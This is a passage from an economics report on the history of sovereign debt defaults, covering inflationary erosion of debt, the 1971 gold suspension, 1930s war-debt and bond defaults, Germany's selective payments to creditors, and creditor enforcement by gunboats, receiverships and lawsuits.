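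It is harder to say whether capped interest rates or surprise inflation reduced the debt more. Acalin and Ball do not separate the two, because nobody surveyed long-term inflation expectations during the war. Reinhart and Sbrancia conclude that financial repression mattered more except in the 1970s, since they found inflation surprises in only 9 to 11 percent of years in the United States. Their method probably understates how often inflation surprised lenders, because it counts only years when inflation was far above their forecast and estimates the forecasts from the whole period, including years lenders had not yet seen.

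### Germany wipes out its debts and restores some of them

Germany financed much of the First World War by borrowing in marks. Afterwards its governments avoided the tax increases and spending cuts needed to service the debt and pay war reparations, and the Reichsbank, its central bank, covered the deficits by creating money. Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues (2024), in *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper-)Inflation*, divide the inflation that followed into two phases. Prices rose 30-fold between November 1918 and June 1922. From July 1922 to November 1923 they rose by more than 50 percent a month, and by the end a dollar cost about 4.2 trillion marks.

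The German hyperinflation of 1923 took little more from holders of old bonds, because marks lent in late 1918 had already lost about 97% of their purchasing power by the middle of 1922. Private borrowers gained along with the state. Brunnermeier and colleagues found that inflation wiped out companies' old debts and that bankruptcies fell sharply.

German courts began to restore private debts almost as soon as the currency was stable. In *RGZ 107, 78* (1923), the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court, heard the case of a landowner who had paid off a 13,000-mark mortgage and its overdue interest with 18,980 paper marks in 1920, when the cost of living had risen tenfold. The lower courts had accepted the payment, but the Reichsgericht reversed them. It held that the currency laws had assumed paper marks would keep roughly the value of gold, and that the civil code's duty of good faith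 took precedence once that assumption failed. It set no fixed rate for revaluing debts and left judges to weigh the increase in the land's value, the debtor's means and other circumstances in each case.

The government treated its own debt less generously than private debt. It first suspended payments on public debt, at least until it had paid its reparations, according to Time's contemporary report *GERMANY*. Two laws of July 1925 then fixed what creditors would get. One woman who was owed 6,000 marks on a 1911 mortgage received a claim for 1,500 new Reichsmarks, or 25 percent, while her 500-mark government bond became a claim for 12.50 Reichsmarks, or 2.5 percent.

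Germany paid more on some public bonds to lenders who could prove that they had bought before July 1920, redeeming their new bonds by lot at five times face value. Broner, Martin and Ventura's account of resale predicts that a government will find it hard to single out the original owners of its debt, but Germany did so using paper records.

A woman sued the German state for the 5,000 Reichsmarks she had lost. She alleged that ministers had deliberately caused the inflation to benefit the state as a debtor, and had deceived the public about the mark. The Reichsgericht rejected her claim in 1927 without deciding whether the ministers had done so (the ruling was published in *Währungspolitik des Reichs*, 1929). It held that officials who ran the currency owed their duty to the state and the public, so no individual could sue them for failing in it. The court described the revaluation law as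 a partial expropriation that was lawful even without compensation. It also reasoned that paying such claims would raise taxes and damage the state's credit.

The court expected the state to borrow more easily if it left old creditors unpaid, which is the opposite of what the reputation theory predicts. New lenders may well prefer a borrower with few old debts, provided they believe it will repay them.

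### The closing of the gold window in 1971

After the United States cancelled its gold promises to the public, it still promised gold to foreign governments. Under the Bretton Woods system, the currency arrangement the Allies negotiated in 1944, a foreign central bank could exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, the price Roosevelt had set in 1934. President Richard Nixon suspended these exchanges on 15 August 1971.

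When Nixon suspended gold convertibility in August 1971, the United States had about $10 billion in gold, and foreign governments and central banks held at least three times as much in dollars. The United States could not have redeemed all those dollars at $35 an ounce. It could have raised interest rates to make dollars more attractive, or openly set a higher gold price and paid out less gold per dollar. Nixon did not want a recession before an election, so the suspension was at least partly a refusal to pay.

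The central banks could do little. Their right to gold came from an arrangement between governments, which they had no practical way to enforce in court. Selling their dollars would raise the value of their own currencies, hurting their exporters and reducing the value of their remaining dollars. The best protection had been to ask for gold early, as France did in the 1960s. West Germany, which relied on American troops for its defense, had promised in 1967 not to do so. A central bank that bought a million ounces for $35 million in 1970 held gold worth more than four times as much by the end of 1974.

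Nixon also imposed a 10 percent surcharge on imports to press other countries to raise the value of their currencies. In December 1971 the main industrial countries agreed on new exchange rates and an official gold price of $38 an ounce, but the United States did not resume selling gold. Foreign central banks kept accumulating dollars through the 1970s. Their Treasury securities still paid interest, and no other market was large enough to replace the Treasury market.

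The episode fits the sanctions theory better than the reputation theory. The United States broke its promise to its closest allies, and they kept lending to it. Their dependence on the United States also helps explain who held gold when the promise ended.

### Did lenders charge for the risk?

Many economists would not call inflation a default. Buyers of dollar bonds know that the government controls the supply of dollars, and they can demand a higher yield in return. If yields were high enough on average, they compensated lenders as a group for the years in which inflation hurt them.

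The evidence on whether lenders anticipate inflation is mixed. In the surveys that Acalin and Ball used, forecasters underestimated inflation for most of the late 1960s and the 1970s, and their ten-year forecasts were much too low. From the 1980s until 2021 they usually overestimated it, so lenders to the Treasury did better than they had expected, but someone who bought long-term bonds in 1965 and retired in 1979 got none of that gain. In Germany, even traders with money at stake were slow to anticipate inflation. Brunnermeier and colleagues report that forward contracts, which fix a price today for currency delivered later, did not imply a sharp fall in the mark until July 1922.

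Lenders react once they learn to expect inflation. Argentina's government debt lost real value in every year but one between 1945 and 1980, at an average of 21.5 percent a year. Its lenders largely stopped buying peso debt, and by the early 1980s less than half of its public debt was domestic. In 1982 it defaulted on its foreign debts, which it could not inflate away. Yet Reinhart and Sbrancia estimate that Britain, with an average real rate of about −2 percent, gained about as much relative to GDP as Argentina did in a typical year of negative real rates, because Britain still had a large stock of debt to erode. A government that erodes its debt a little each year can apparently keep its lenders for decades.

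A loss can be a default even if lenders charged for the risk in advance. Buyers of risky foreign bonds earned extra yield for the chance of not being paid, and the states that failed to pay them still defaulted. It seems more useful to ask whether lenders were free to refuse the debt. An investor who chose a long-term dollar bond in 1965 gambled on inflation and lost. A bank or pension fund that had to hold government debt at a capped yield could not charge for inflation risk even if it understood that risk well, so "partial default" fits its loss better.

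Rules that steer domestic savings into government debt have returned in milder forms. Reinhart and Sbrancia note that Spain's social security reserve fund raised its holdings of Spanish government bonds from 50 percent of its portfolio in 2007 to 97.5 percent in 2012. They also note that a 2010 Irish law directed the national pension reserve to invest in Irish government securities. In the 1970s, evasion of capital controls and lending outside the regulated banks weakened the older rules. A state with advanced AI could probably monitor payments closely enough to stop much of both.

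### Indexed bonds and what a state can still change

An inflation-indexed bond protects the lender much as a gold clause does, but with a price index in place of gold. The US Treasury has sold such bonds since 1997. The principal rises with consumer prices and the Treasury pays interest on the higher amount, so the government gains nothing on this debt from surprise inflation. After ten years of 5.5 percent inflation, a principal of 100 becomes about 171.

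Governments still control the index that sets payments on inflation-linked bonds. From 2007 Argentina's government interfered with its statistics office, and official inflation stayed far below independent estimates for years, which cut the payments on index-linked peso bonds. Britain made a lawful change with a similar effect when it announced in 2020 that from 2030 it would calculate the index behind its inflation-linked bonds by a method that usually gives lower inflation. The older method had known flaws, but holders had bought bonds tied to it, and the government offered them no compensation. US indexed bonds have some protection, since the Treasury is to substitute another index if the existing one changes fundamentally to investors' detriment, though the Treasury itself judges whether that has happened.

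Taxes can also undo the protection that indexed bonds give against inflation. The United States taxes the yearly increase in principal as income. Suppose an investor holds $100 of indexed bonds that pay 1 percent, inflation is 5.5 percent and the tax rate is 30 percent. She receives $5.50 in extra principal and about $1.06 in interest, and pays about $1.97 in tax. She ends the year with $104.59, which buys what $99.10 bought at the start. A higher tax rate would cost her more without changing the bond's terms. A legislature could also cancel the indexation, as Congress canceled gold clauses.

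Rapid progress in AI would make the price index harder to calculate. When a new product replaces an old one, statisticians estimate how much of the price difference reflects better quality and count only the rest as inflation. If AI services improved very quickly, those estimates could lower measured inflation by several percentage points a year, and it would be hard to tell whether an error in them was honest or deliberate.

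Even an accurate price index preserves only buying power. If output quadrupled in ten years, an indexed claim would still buy roughly the same goods. People who were promised a share of the gains from AI would need payments tied to output or profits, and the state would define and measure output and profits too.

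## War debts and foreign bonds in the 1930s

Inflation hits everyone who holds a currency, so a government that uses it has little control over who loses. In the 1930s dozens of governments instead stopped paying foreign debts, and many kept paying some creditors while others got nothing. These defaults are good evidence of which creditors a state pays when it can choose. Americans fared badly, both as taxpayers whose government had lent to the wartime Allies and as holders of foreign bonds.

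### The Allied war debts

During the First World War and the reconstruction that followed, the US government lent about $10 billion to its allies and to several new European states. Britain borrowed the most, and lent even more to other Allies. Between 1923 and 1930 the debtors signed agreements that spread their payments to the United States over more than 50 years, mostly at interest rates of 3.5 percent or less. The debtors expected to cover much of the cost from reparations, the payments the victors imposed on Germany, but the United States never accepted that the debts and reparations were linked.

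In June 1931, with Germany in a banking crisis, President Herbert Hoover proposed a one-year halt to war debt and reparation payments, and the governments concerned agreed within weeks. At a conference in Lausanne in July 1932, the European creditors gave up nearly all further reparations, on the private understanding that the United States would reduce the war debts in return, but it did not. The next instalment to the United States fell due on 15 December. Britain paid its $95.6 million in gold, and Italy, Czechoslovakia and Finland also paid. Belgium, Poland and France did not. The French prime minister, Édouard Herriot, had wanted to pay the $19 million due, and the Chamber of Deputies voted him out of office over it.

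In 1933 Britain switched to token payments, which acknowledged the debt without servicing it. It paid $10 million of the $76 million due in June and $7.5 million of the $118 million due in December, about 9 percent of the total, and President Roosevelt said he did not regard it as in default. In April 1934 Congress passed the Johnson Act, which made it a crime for Americans to lend to governments in default on debts to the United States. The administration then told Britain that only full payment of the June instalment would keep it out of default. Because a government that made token payments now faced the same penalty as one that paid nothing, there was no longer a reason to make them. Britain stopped paying altogether, as did every other debtor except Finland.

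*Sovereign Debt Relief and its Aftermath* (Reinhart and Trebesch, 2015) measures what the debtors gained by ceasing to pay the United States and Britain in 1934.

| Debtor | Owed to the United States | Owed to Britain | Relief at face value, share of debtor's GDP | Relief at present value, share of debtor's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $4.7 billion | none | 24.5 percent | 19.5 percent |
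| France | $4.0 billion | $3.4 billion | 52.2 percent | 25.1 percent |
| Italy | $2.0 billion | $1.1 billion | 36.4 percent | 11.5 percent |
| Belgium | $0.4 billion | $0.06 billion | 4.1 percent | 2.7 percent |
| Finland (paid) | $0.009 billion | none | 0.2 percent | 0.2 percent |

Reinhart and Trebesch prefer the face value, because the loans would have fallen due before 1934 if the creditors had not rescheduled them so generously. The present value seems a better measure of what the refusal itself saved, since the debtors had already received the rest of the relief in the 1920s. Britain and France saved a great deal on either measure.

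### Could Britain and France have paid?

France could have made the $19 million payment it refused in 1932. The Bank of France held more than $3 billion in gold, and the payment was about 0.6 percent of that. Later instalments were larger, but the French deputies objected on principle to paying when Germany no longer did.

Whether Britain could have paid is a closer question. The two instalments due in 1933 came to $194 million, or about 1 percent of British GDP. Britain would have had to earn or buy the dollars, and American tariffs made them hard to earn. But the Treasury ended the financial year in March 1934 with a surplus of £31 million, roughly $155 million, and the government used its improved finances to cut income tax and restore unemployment benefits. It could have paid the instalments by scaling back these measures.

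Britain also had a better excuse than France. Other governments owed it $5.5 billion, more than it owed the United States, and most of them had stopped paying it after Lausanne. Voters would not have understood why Britain alone should pay its creditor in full after its debtors had stopped. Judging by the 1934 budget, though, Britain could have kept paying the United States and refused to.

### What the refusal cost

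The countries that defaulted on their war debts suffered almost no penalty in the first five years. Moody's kept its ratings of Britain and France at Aa or Aaa, which Reinhart and Trebesch find puzzling after defaults worth more than 20 percent of GDP, though they allow that ratings in those years may not have meant much. The yield on British government bonds was close to 3 percent in 1934, lower than before the default. Among the defaulting countries with income figures, output per person rose by about 20 percent in the five years after 1934. Recovery from the Depression and the start of rearmament must account for a good part of that rise, but the figures show no sign of a penalty for defaulting.

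Because Britain and France had defaulted, the Johnson Act barred them from borrowing in New York, and from 1939 they had to pay cash for American weapons. Britain sold off its investments in the United States and had almost run out of dollars by the end of 1940. Congress then approved Lend-Lease, under which the United States supplied Britain and its empire with about $30 billion in goods without asking for payment in money. The American government cared much more about keeping Britain in the war than about the old debt. In 1946 it lent Britain another $3.75 billion. Britain paid that loan off in 2006, while the US Treasury's accounts still listed the debts of 1934 as unpaid. None of the large debtors ever denied owing its war debts, so in this report's terms they defaulted without repudiating.

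Finland's good repayment record cost it little, since its whole debt to the United States was $8.7 million. Americans admired Finland for paying, and when the Soviet Union invaded it in November 1939, the United States gave it a $10 million credit but barred it from spending the money on weapons. Britain, which had defaulted on more than 500 times as much, received far more help because its survival mattered more to American security.

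The war debts are evidence against the reputation theory, but they don't fit the sanctions theory easily either. The United States had the world's largest economy, and Britain sold to it, borrowed from it and might need its protection. Washington could have hurt Britain but chose a weak penalty that it soon set aside. Reinhart and Trebesch point out that the unpaid debts came to 17.6 percent of American GDP, about as much as the US government gained by abrogating the gold clauses. Washington imposed that loss on its own bondholders, who could not stop it, but failed to collect from its allies. An ally with a claim on a state that controls AI would presumably have less power over its debtor than the United States had over Britain.

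### Foreign bonds: who stopped and who paid

Governments had also sold bonds to the public in New York and London during the 1920s. When export prices collapsed and new lending largely stopped, Bolivia stopped paying in January 1931, and Peru, Chile and Brazil followed within the year. By 1934 about fifteen Latin American governments had defaulted at least in part, as had much of central and eastern Europe, including Austria, Hungary, Greece, Yugoslavia and Germany. Greece remained in default until 1964 and Hungary until 1967. Switzerland, Ireland and the Scandinavian countries paid throughout.

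Most of these governments were short of money when they stopped paying, because their exports had lost more than half their value. A few that were also in trouble kept paying, and in Latin America the main ones were Argentina, Haiti and the Dominican Republic. Haiti and the Dominican Republic had little choice, because American officials supervised their customs revenue. Argentina depended on the British market for its beef, and in a 1933 treaty Britain guaranteed it a share of that market and a claim on the sterling it earned there. That explains why Argentina paid its British creditors, but not why it also paid holders of its dollar bonds, since the United States bought little from Argentina. Argentine leaders may have thought they would need to borrow in New York again.

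In 1931 Australia cut the interest on its domestic bonds by 22.5 percent, suspended payments on its war debt to the British government, and paid private bondholders in London in full. Its exports depended on Britain, and it expected to borrow in London again, so the case fits both theories, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that domestic creditors always come first because they vote. The government persuaded Australians that everyone at home should share the sacrifice, and wages and pensions fell at the same time.

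### Settling with bondholders

British bondholders had an old, well-connected council to negotiate for them, which Parliament had made quasi-official in 1898. Americans had only temporary committees until December 1933, when the Roosevelt administration helped set up the Foreign Bondholders Protective Council, a private body that bargained with defaulting governments and advised bondholders on whether to accept an offer. According to *Sovereign debt restructurings and international trade* (Accominotti, Albers and colleagues, 2023), the Council was weak from the start. The federal securities regulator stopped banks from funding it, and former Hoover officials filled its board, so Roosevelt's officials largely ignored it. By one estimate, 600,000 Americans held defaulted foreign bonds, many of them people of modest means, but the administration cared more about selling exports to Latin America,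 and later about having allies there, than about the bondholders' claims.

Mexico's settlement of November 1942 was among the harshest. Mexico had paid very little on its foreign bonds since 1914, when revolution had cut off its revenue. It now agreed with a committee of bankers under Thomas Lamont of J.P. Morgan to pay one peso for every dollar of principal. The peso was worth about 20.6 cents, so a bond of $1,000 became a claim of about $206. The agreement cancelled nearly all the overdue interest. On a 5 percent bond, 28 years of unpaid interest without compounding would have come to $1,400, so the creditor received $206 of a claim of $2,400 and lost 91 percent. (The true loss was a little smaller, because Mexico had paid some interest in the 1920s.)

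By 1942 Mexico was earning well from wartime exports and could have offered its bondholders more, but they had no way to insist. In 1941, while the bonds were still in default, the US government had agreed to support the peso and lend Mexico money for roads because it wanted Mexico on its side in the war. A debtor has little reason to settle generously with its creditors when it can borrow from their government.

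Other settlements were milder but came slowly. Brazil reached a lasting one in 1943, Chile in 1948 and Peru in the early 1950s. In the meantime, some governments bought back their own bonds at the low market prices that followed default. From 1935, Chile set aside half of certain copper and nitrate revenues for this. If a bond with a face value of 100 trades at 15, a government with 15 to spend can either retire the whole debt or pay a small part of the interest on it. Holders who sold at 15 lost 85 percent of face value, a loss that does not appear in the settlement terms.

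Economists returned to these bonds during the debt crisis of the 1980s. Barry Eichengreen and Richard Portes estimated that investors who bought foreign bonds in the 1920s and held them to the end earned roughly 4 percent a year on dollar bonds and somewhat above 5 percent on sterling bonds. These returns were much lower than the 7 or 8 percent that many of the bonds promised, and about what US Treasury bonds paid when the foreign bonds were issued. Results varied widely between countries, but those that paid made up for those that did not. British investors did better largely because they had lent more to the empire, which mostly paid. Peter Lindert and Peter Morton followed ten borrowing governments from 1850 onwards and found that lenders earned slightly more over the whole period than they would have on safe bonds at home.

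Erika Jorgensen and Jeffrey Sachs compared Argentina, which paid, with Bolivia, Chile, Colombia and Peru, which did not. The defaulters saved a good deal of money, and Argentina got no better access to private lenders in the decades after the war. Lindert and Morton likewise concluded that investors gave little weight to a government's past record. But the bond market was closed to nearly all of Latin America from the war until about 1960, so lenders had little opportunity to reward a good payer. The comparison is therefore a less clear defeat for the reputation theory than it is often taken to be. It also doesn't show what Argentina's government could reasonably have expected in 1933, when it had to decide.

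### Germany ranks its creditors

The German default is the best test of the two theories because one government owed the same kind of bond to people in several countries and treated those bondholders differently. The most important bonds were the Dawes loan of 1924, which paid 7 percent, and the Young loan of 1930. German cities, states and companies had also borrowed heavily abroad, especially from Americans.

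The German government called its difficulty a transfer problem. It could collect marks from its taxpayers, but it had to pay foreigners in foreign currency, which a country normally earns by exporting more than it imports. In May 1933 the Reichsbank announced that its reserves were running out. Under a compromise reached in June, Germany would continue full service on the Dawes and Young bonds. Holders of all other bonds would get half of their interest in foreign currency and half in scrip, which a Reichsbank subsidiary would buy back at 50 percent of face value. Holders who sold their scrip back therefore received 75 percent of their interest.

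The shortage was real, but the government's own choices had made it worse. One of its main aims was to import raw materials for rearmament, and dollars paid to bondholders could not be used for that. Schacht, the president of the Reichsbank, said in June 1934 that this was "no case of inability to pay, but merely a transfer problem."

Creditors' governments soon began to compete for better terms. In September 1933 Switzerland offered to import more German goods if its residents could exchange their scrip at full value, and Germany agreed. The Netherlands got a similar deal. Both countries bought far more from Germany than they sold to it, and so supplied it with foreign currency. John Foster Dulles represented American bondholders, who were the worst placed to compete. He protested, correctly, that Germany was inviting creditors "to compete with each other in exerting such pressure."

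American holders of German bonds were in a weak position because the United States sold more to Germany than it bought. A creditor country could threaten to set up a clearing, in which its importers paid a government office for German goods and the office used the money to pay the country's own exporters and bondholders. Suppose Britain buys 100 from Germany and sells it 60. The office can pay the British exporters and still have 40 for bondholders. If the United States buys 60 and sells 100, the office runs out before it has paid all the exporters, and the bondholders get nothing.

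On 14 June 1934 Schacht suspended all transfers on long-term foreign debt for six months, including the Dawes and Young loans. Within two weeks the British Parliament passed a law that allowed the government to impose a clearing, and a German negotiator in London reported that the British would certainly use it. German officials also worried about raw materials, because the British Empire supplied 15 to 19 percent of Germany's raw material imports through the 1930s and London banks financed much of the rest. On 4 July Germany agreed to keep paying British holders of the Dawes and Young bonds in full. In October it paid American holders of the Dawes loan three quarters of the interest due.

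| Where the holder lived | What the holder's government could do | Interest in foreign currency on the 7 percent Dawes bond |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Little, because Germany earned no net dollars there | Cut by a quarter in October 1934 |
| Switzerland | Seize German export receipts | 7 percent, then 4.5 percent from April 1935 |
| Netherlands | Seize German export receipts | 7 percent, then 3.5 percent from June 1935 |
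| France | Seize German export receipts or tax German goods | 7 percent, then 5 percent from 1938 |
| Britain | Seize export receipts, and restrict raw materials and trade credit | 7 percent, then 5 percent from 1938 |

Germany could have paid the Americans the money it withheld in October 1934. The American part of the Dawes loan was $110 million when it was issued, so a half-yearly payment was at most $3.85 million, and the quarter that Germany withheld was less than $1 million. Germany paid another group of creditors in full, so it was plainly choosing to underpay the Americans. Lamont thought Schacht was holding back the money to make the United States buy more German goods.

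Michael Tomz has used the same facts to argue against the sanctions theory. Germany's total trade with the United States was larger than its trade with Britain, so if it feared losing trade, it should have treated American creditors well. Accominotti and colleagues reply that Germany cared about its trade balance rather than total trade, because it wanted trade that left it with foreign currency or raw materials. Their reply seems right, and German officials gave the same reason at the time. The German ambassador in Washington said Europeans got better terms because Germany had favorable trade balances with their countries.

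The power to seize receipts had its limits. Switzerland and the Netherlands had the strongest position on paper but did worse than Britain after 1934. They and France set up clearings, which were slow and bureaucratic. German exports to them stagnated or shrank, so the clearings collected too little to pay bondholders, and Germany cut the bondholders' interest. Britain used the threat of seizing receipts to get a deal and then let German goods in, and German exports to Britain held up. Accominotti and colleagues trace the difference to domestic politics. British bondholders had influence, and so did London banks with frozen short-term loans in Germany, which a trade war might have made worthless. Swiss and Dutch farmers and manufacturers wanted protection from German goods and had more influence than bondholders. In their account, bondholders got paid where powerful groups at home wanted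 the same thing.

### One bond, four prices

Bond prices can be used to check this without relying on anyone's account of motives. In *Selective Default Expectations*, Accominotti, Albers and Oosterlinck collected daily prices of the sterling Dawes bond in London, Paris, Amsterdam and Zurich from 1930 to 1939. The bonds were identical in currency, interest and maturity. Until June 1934 they traded at nearly the same price in all four cities, because dealers could buy where the price was lower and sell where it was higher.

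After the moratorium the creditor governments closed that route. A seller in London had to prove that a British subject had owned the bond on 15 June 1934, and other countries made similar rules. After that, the bond yielded on average 6.3 percentage points more in Paris than in London, even though French and British holders received the same payments until the war. Differences in how easily holders could sell explain very little of the gap. Investors evidently thought that Germany would stop paying the French before it stopped paying the British. This fear accounted for about a third of the bond's extra yield over safe British bonds on the continental markets.

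Resale protected weak creditors while the market was open. Continental holders sold to Londoners, and by 1934 British investors held 64 percent of the French portion of the loan still circulating abroad and 88 percent of the Belgian portion. Anyone who sold in time shared in Britain's bargaining power. Broner, Martin and Ventura expected a defaulting government to shut the market so that it could discriminate among creditors. Here the creditors' own governments shut it, once the stronger ones had special terms to keep for their own residents, and weak creditors lost the protection of resale.

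Courts did not help bondholders who were left out of Germany's payments. A Swedish holder of Young bonds sued the loan's trustee, the Bank for International Settlements, in a Swiss court for passing on payments only to favored holders. The court agreed that Germany had broken its promise to treat holders equally, but found that the trustee was only following Germany's instructions.

### Buying back the debt at a discount

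Germany said it was short of foreign currency, yet it used some of that currency to buy back its own bonds abroad. Papadia and Schioppa (2024), in *Foreign Debt, Capital Controls, and Secondary Markets*, call this one of history's largest debt repatriations. German bonds were cheap in New York, where holders expected little, and much more expensive inside Germany, where the debtor still paid interest in marks. At hypothetical prices, an exporter who earned $40 could buy a bond with a face value of $100 in New York and sell it in Berlin for marks worth $80 at the official rate.

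Permission to do this was therefore a gift from the government. Papadia and Schioppa find that the authorities strictly controlled ordinary private purchases, since a rush to buy would have drained the reserves, but let selected people and firms profit. They interpret the permissions as a way of winning political support at home. The state also gained because each repurchase reduced what Germany owed abroad. Its own default had made the bonds cheap to buy back, especially those held by the foreign creditors it paid least.

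The German record supports the sanctions theory better than any other case so far. A government that cared about its reputation among lenders in general would have avoided treating holders of the same bond so differently, and the Nazi government seems to have cared little about borrowing abroad again. It paid those who controlled what it needed for rearmament. But Hitler was also courting Britain politically in these years, and nobody can separate that motive from fear that Britain would impose a clearing. Germany stopped all these payments when war broke out in September 1939.

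### The London agreement of 1953

West Germany settled these debts after the war, along with its debts for postwar aid. The London Agreement on German External Debts, signed in February 1953, cut claims of about 30 billion marks roughly in half. It left the principal of the Dawes bonds unchanged and lowered the interest from 7 percent to 5.5 percent for the American portion and 5 percent for the others. American holders, whom Germany had treated worst in 1934, received slightly better terms than British holders. By then the United States had become the main occupying power and by far the largest creditor.

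Germany had left many of the bonds it repurchased uncancelled, and Soviet troops took large numbers of them from the vaults in Berlin in 1945. To avoid paying whoever now held them, West Germany required owners to prove that their bonds had been outside Germany on 1 January 1945.

The 1953 London Debt Agreement kept West Germany's payments low, at 567 million marks a year for the first five years, or about 3 percent of its 1953 export earnings. The agreement assumed that West Germany would pay out of a trade surplus, which gave creditors a reason to buy German goods. This reflected the experience of the 1930s clearing arrangements, which had severely restricted the trade that was supposed to pay the bondholders.

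Konrad Adenauer's government had strong reasons to settle. In 1951 the occupying powers had made accepting the prewar debts a condition of easing their control, and the new state wanted both sovereignty and credit. The United States also cut its claim for postwar aid from about $3 billion to little more than $1 billion, on condition that West Germany came to terms with the prewar bondholders. Bulow and Rogoff suggested that private creditors and a debtor can sometimes get the creditors' taxpayers to pay part of a settlement, as happened here. Under the agreement, some of the interest that had built up since 1945 was not due until Germany reunified, which few people in 1953 can have expected soon. Germany began paying it after 1990 and made the last payment in October 2010.

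## Warships, foreign control of finances, and lawsuits

Before 1914, creditors' governments sometimes took over a defaulter's tax offices and occasionally sent warships. The strongest threat Germany faced from its creditors in the 1930s was milder, the seizure of its export earnings. Since the 1970s, private creditors have used American and British courts instead. Each of these methods has made some states pay.

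### Foreign officials in the tax office

The Ottoman Empire stopped paying its European bondholders in 1875 and 1876, and then lost a war with Russia. In December 1881 the sultan issued a decree that cut the debt roughly in half and handed several taxes to the new Ottoman Public Debt Administration, run by a council of the bondholders' representatives. Its officials, who eventually numbered more than 5,000, collected taxes on salt, spirits, stamps, fish and silk, and the money went to the creditors without entering the Ottoman treasury. By the eve of the First World War it collected more than a quarter of the empire's revenue. The government could borrow again, much more cheaply than before 1875, because lenders trusted the Administration to collect for them.

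In 1876 Egypt's ruler, the khedive Ismail, suspended payment on debts of about £90 million. A commission of European officials, the Caisse de la Dette, received the revenue assigned to the bondholders, and British and French controllers supervised the rest of the budget. When Ismail resisted, the two governments persuaded the Ottoman sultan, his nominal overlord, to depose him in 1879. Army officers led by Ahmed Urabi then rebelled against foreign control, and in the summer of 1882 a British fleet bombarded Alexandria and a British army occupied the country. British troops stayed until 1956. Historians disagree about how far Britain acted for the bondholders, since it also wanted to secure the Suez Canal, its route to India. The prime minister, William Gladstone, had about a third of his investments in bonds secured on Egypt's tribute to the sultan.

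Pénet and Flores Zendejas (2021), in *Sovereign Debt Diplomacies*, call the methods of 1820 to 1933 "imperial solutions". These methods suited states that raised much of their money at a few ports and salt works, which a small foreign staff could take over. A modern government collects income tax from employers and sales tax from millions of businesses, so foreigners would have to run most of the country to collect these taxes.

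### The Venezuelan blockade and the American receiverships

In December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela, whose president, Cipriano Castro, had rejected their citizens' claims. Some were for unpaid bonds, but many were for property lost in civil wars or for the promised return on a German-built railway. The fleets captured or sank much of Venezuela's small navy and shelled its coastal forts. In February 1903 Venezuela agreed to set aside 30 percent of the customs revenue of its two main ports for the claims. Citizens of other countries, including the United States and France, also had claims, but their governments had sent no ships. In 1904 an arbitration tribunal at The Hague ruled that the three blockading powers had the right to be paid first, which rewarded them for using force.

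Argentina's foreign minister, Luis María Drago, had protested during the blockade that no government should collect a public debt by force. A weaker version of his rule became an international convention in 1907. Governments that joined it promised not to use force to recover contract debts owed to their citizens, unless the debtor refused arbitration or ignored the result.

President Theodore Roosevelt wanted to remove Europe's excuse for sending ships. In December 1904 he announced that the United States might itself intervene when states in the Western Hemisphere failed to meet their obligations, a policy known as the Roosevelt Corollary. He applied it to the Dominican Republic, which owed about $32 million. From 1905 American officials ran its customs houses, gave the Dominican government 45 percent of the revenue and kept the rest for creditors, who eventually accepted about half of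 what they had claimed. This customs receivership lasted until 1941. By the Depression the United States had set up some form of financial control in nine countries, including Cuba, Nicaragua, Haiti and Liberia.

### How well force worked

Mitchener and Weidenmier (2010), in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment*, use "supersanctions" to mean military pressure or foreign political control that followed a default. In the cases they studied between 1870 and 1913, countries under a supersanction improved their fiscal discipline and spent no further time in default. The working-paper version estimates that the chance of default on new bonds, as implied by their prices, fell by more than 60 percent, and that yield spreads fell by about 8 percentage points.

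Investors also reacted to the threat of force. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2004), in *Empire, Public Goods, and the Roosevelt Corollary*, found that the bond prices of countries in the American sphere of influence rose by an average of 74 percent in the year after Roosevelt announced the corollary. They conclude that debtors settled mainly because of gunboats and the fear of losing sovereignty.

These estimates probably overstate what force achieved. Spreads are highest during a default, and a settlement usually lowers them with or without force. When foreign officials took the money before a government could refuse to pay, the absence of new defaults is also weak evidence of its willingness to pay.

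Michael Tomz, whose 2007 book defends the reputation theory, argues that governments rarely used warships to collect debts for bondholders. British ministers generally treated foreign bonds as a private risk, and the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, publicly declined to intervene in 1891 after Argentina had defaulted. Tomz attributes the Venezuelan blockade mainly to injuries to foreigners and their property. The Greek case also supports his argument, because Greece defaulted in 1893 but the great powers imposed control of its finances only in 1898, after it had lost a war with the Ottoman Empire and needed a loan to pay the indemnity.

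Mitchener and Weidenmier's work supports part of this. *How Are Sovereign Debtors Punished?* reports that trade between creditor and debtor countries did not generally fall after a default between 1870 and 1914. It fell significantly only where creditor countries had used gunboat diplomacy. Mitchener and Weidenmier put the chance that a defaulter would face a supersanction at more than 30 percent. This can be consistent with "rarely" because the figure includes financial control as well as warships, and it implies that up to 70 percent of defaulters faced neither.

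A 30 percent chance of foreign control could still deter a government from defaulting. The threat outweighs the savings from default if the loss from foreign control would be more than about 3.3 times as large (0.3 × 3.3 ≈ 1). Ismail lost his throne, so a ruler could easily have judged the loss to be that large. The threat was only credible against states that a great power could occupy or blockade at little expense.

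The timing makes it hard to tell whether creditors got less after gunboat diplomacy ended. The 1907 convention left exceptions, and by the time American troops left Nicaragua in 1933 and Haiti in 1934, the Depression had already stopped payments across Latin America. The average haircut has been stable over two centuries, which is some evidence that force had not been protecting creditors much, but the average for the years before 1970 combines the gunboat era with the 1930s.

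### Argentina's default and its holdouts

Creditors gained the right to sue foreign states in the 1970s, but few have used it. *The Origins of Argentina's Litigation and Arbitration Saga, 2002-2016* (Porzecanski, 2016) cites a count of 120 lawsuits by banks and investment funds between 1976 and 2010, 102 of them in the United States. Only 30 of 180 defaults led to a suit, and Argentina's 2001 default accounted for 41 of the suits.

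Argentina was in a deep depression when it defaulted on about $80 billion of bonds in December 2001. The economy then recovered quickly. In January 2006 the government repaid its remaining debt to the IMF, about $9.5 billion, ahead of schedule.

In 2005 Argentina offered bondholders new bonds at 25 to 29 cents on the dollar, and its Congress passed a law against reopening the offer. Holders of about 76 percent of the debt accepted. A second exchange in 2010 raised the total to more than 91 percent. By then the government had foreign reserves of about $50 billion and owed the remaining holders roughly $6 billion in principal. It could have paid them at least the principal, but it refused.

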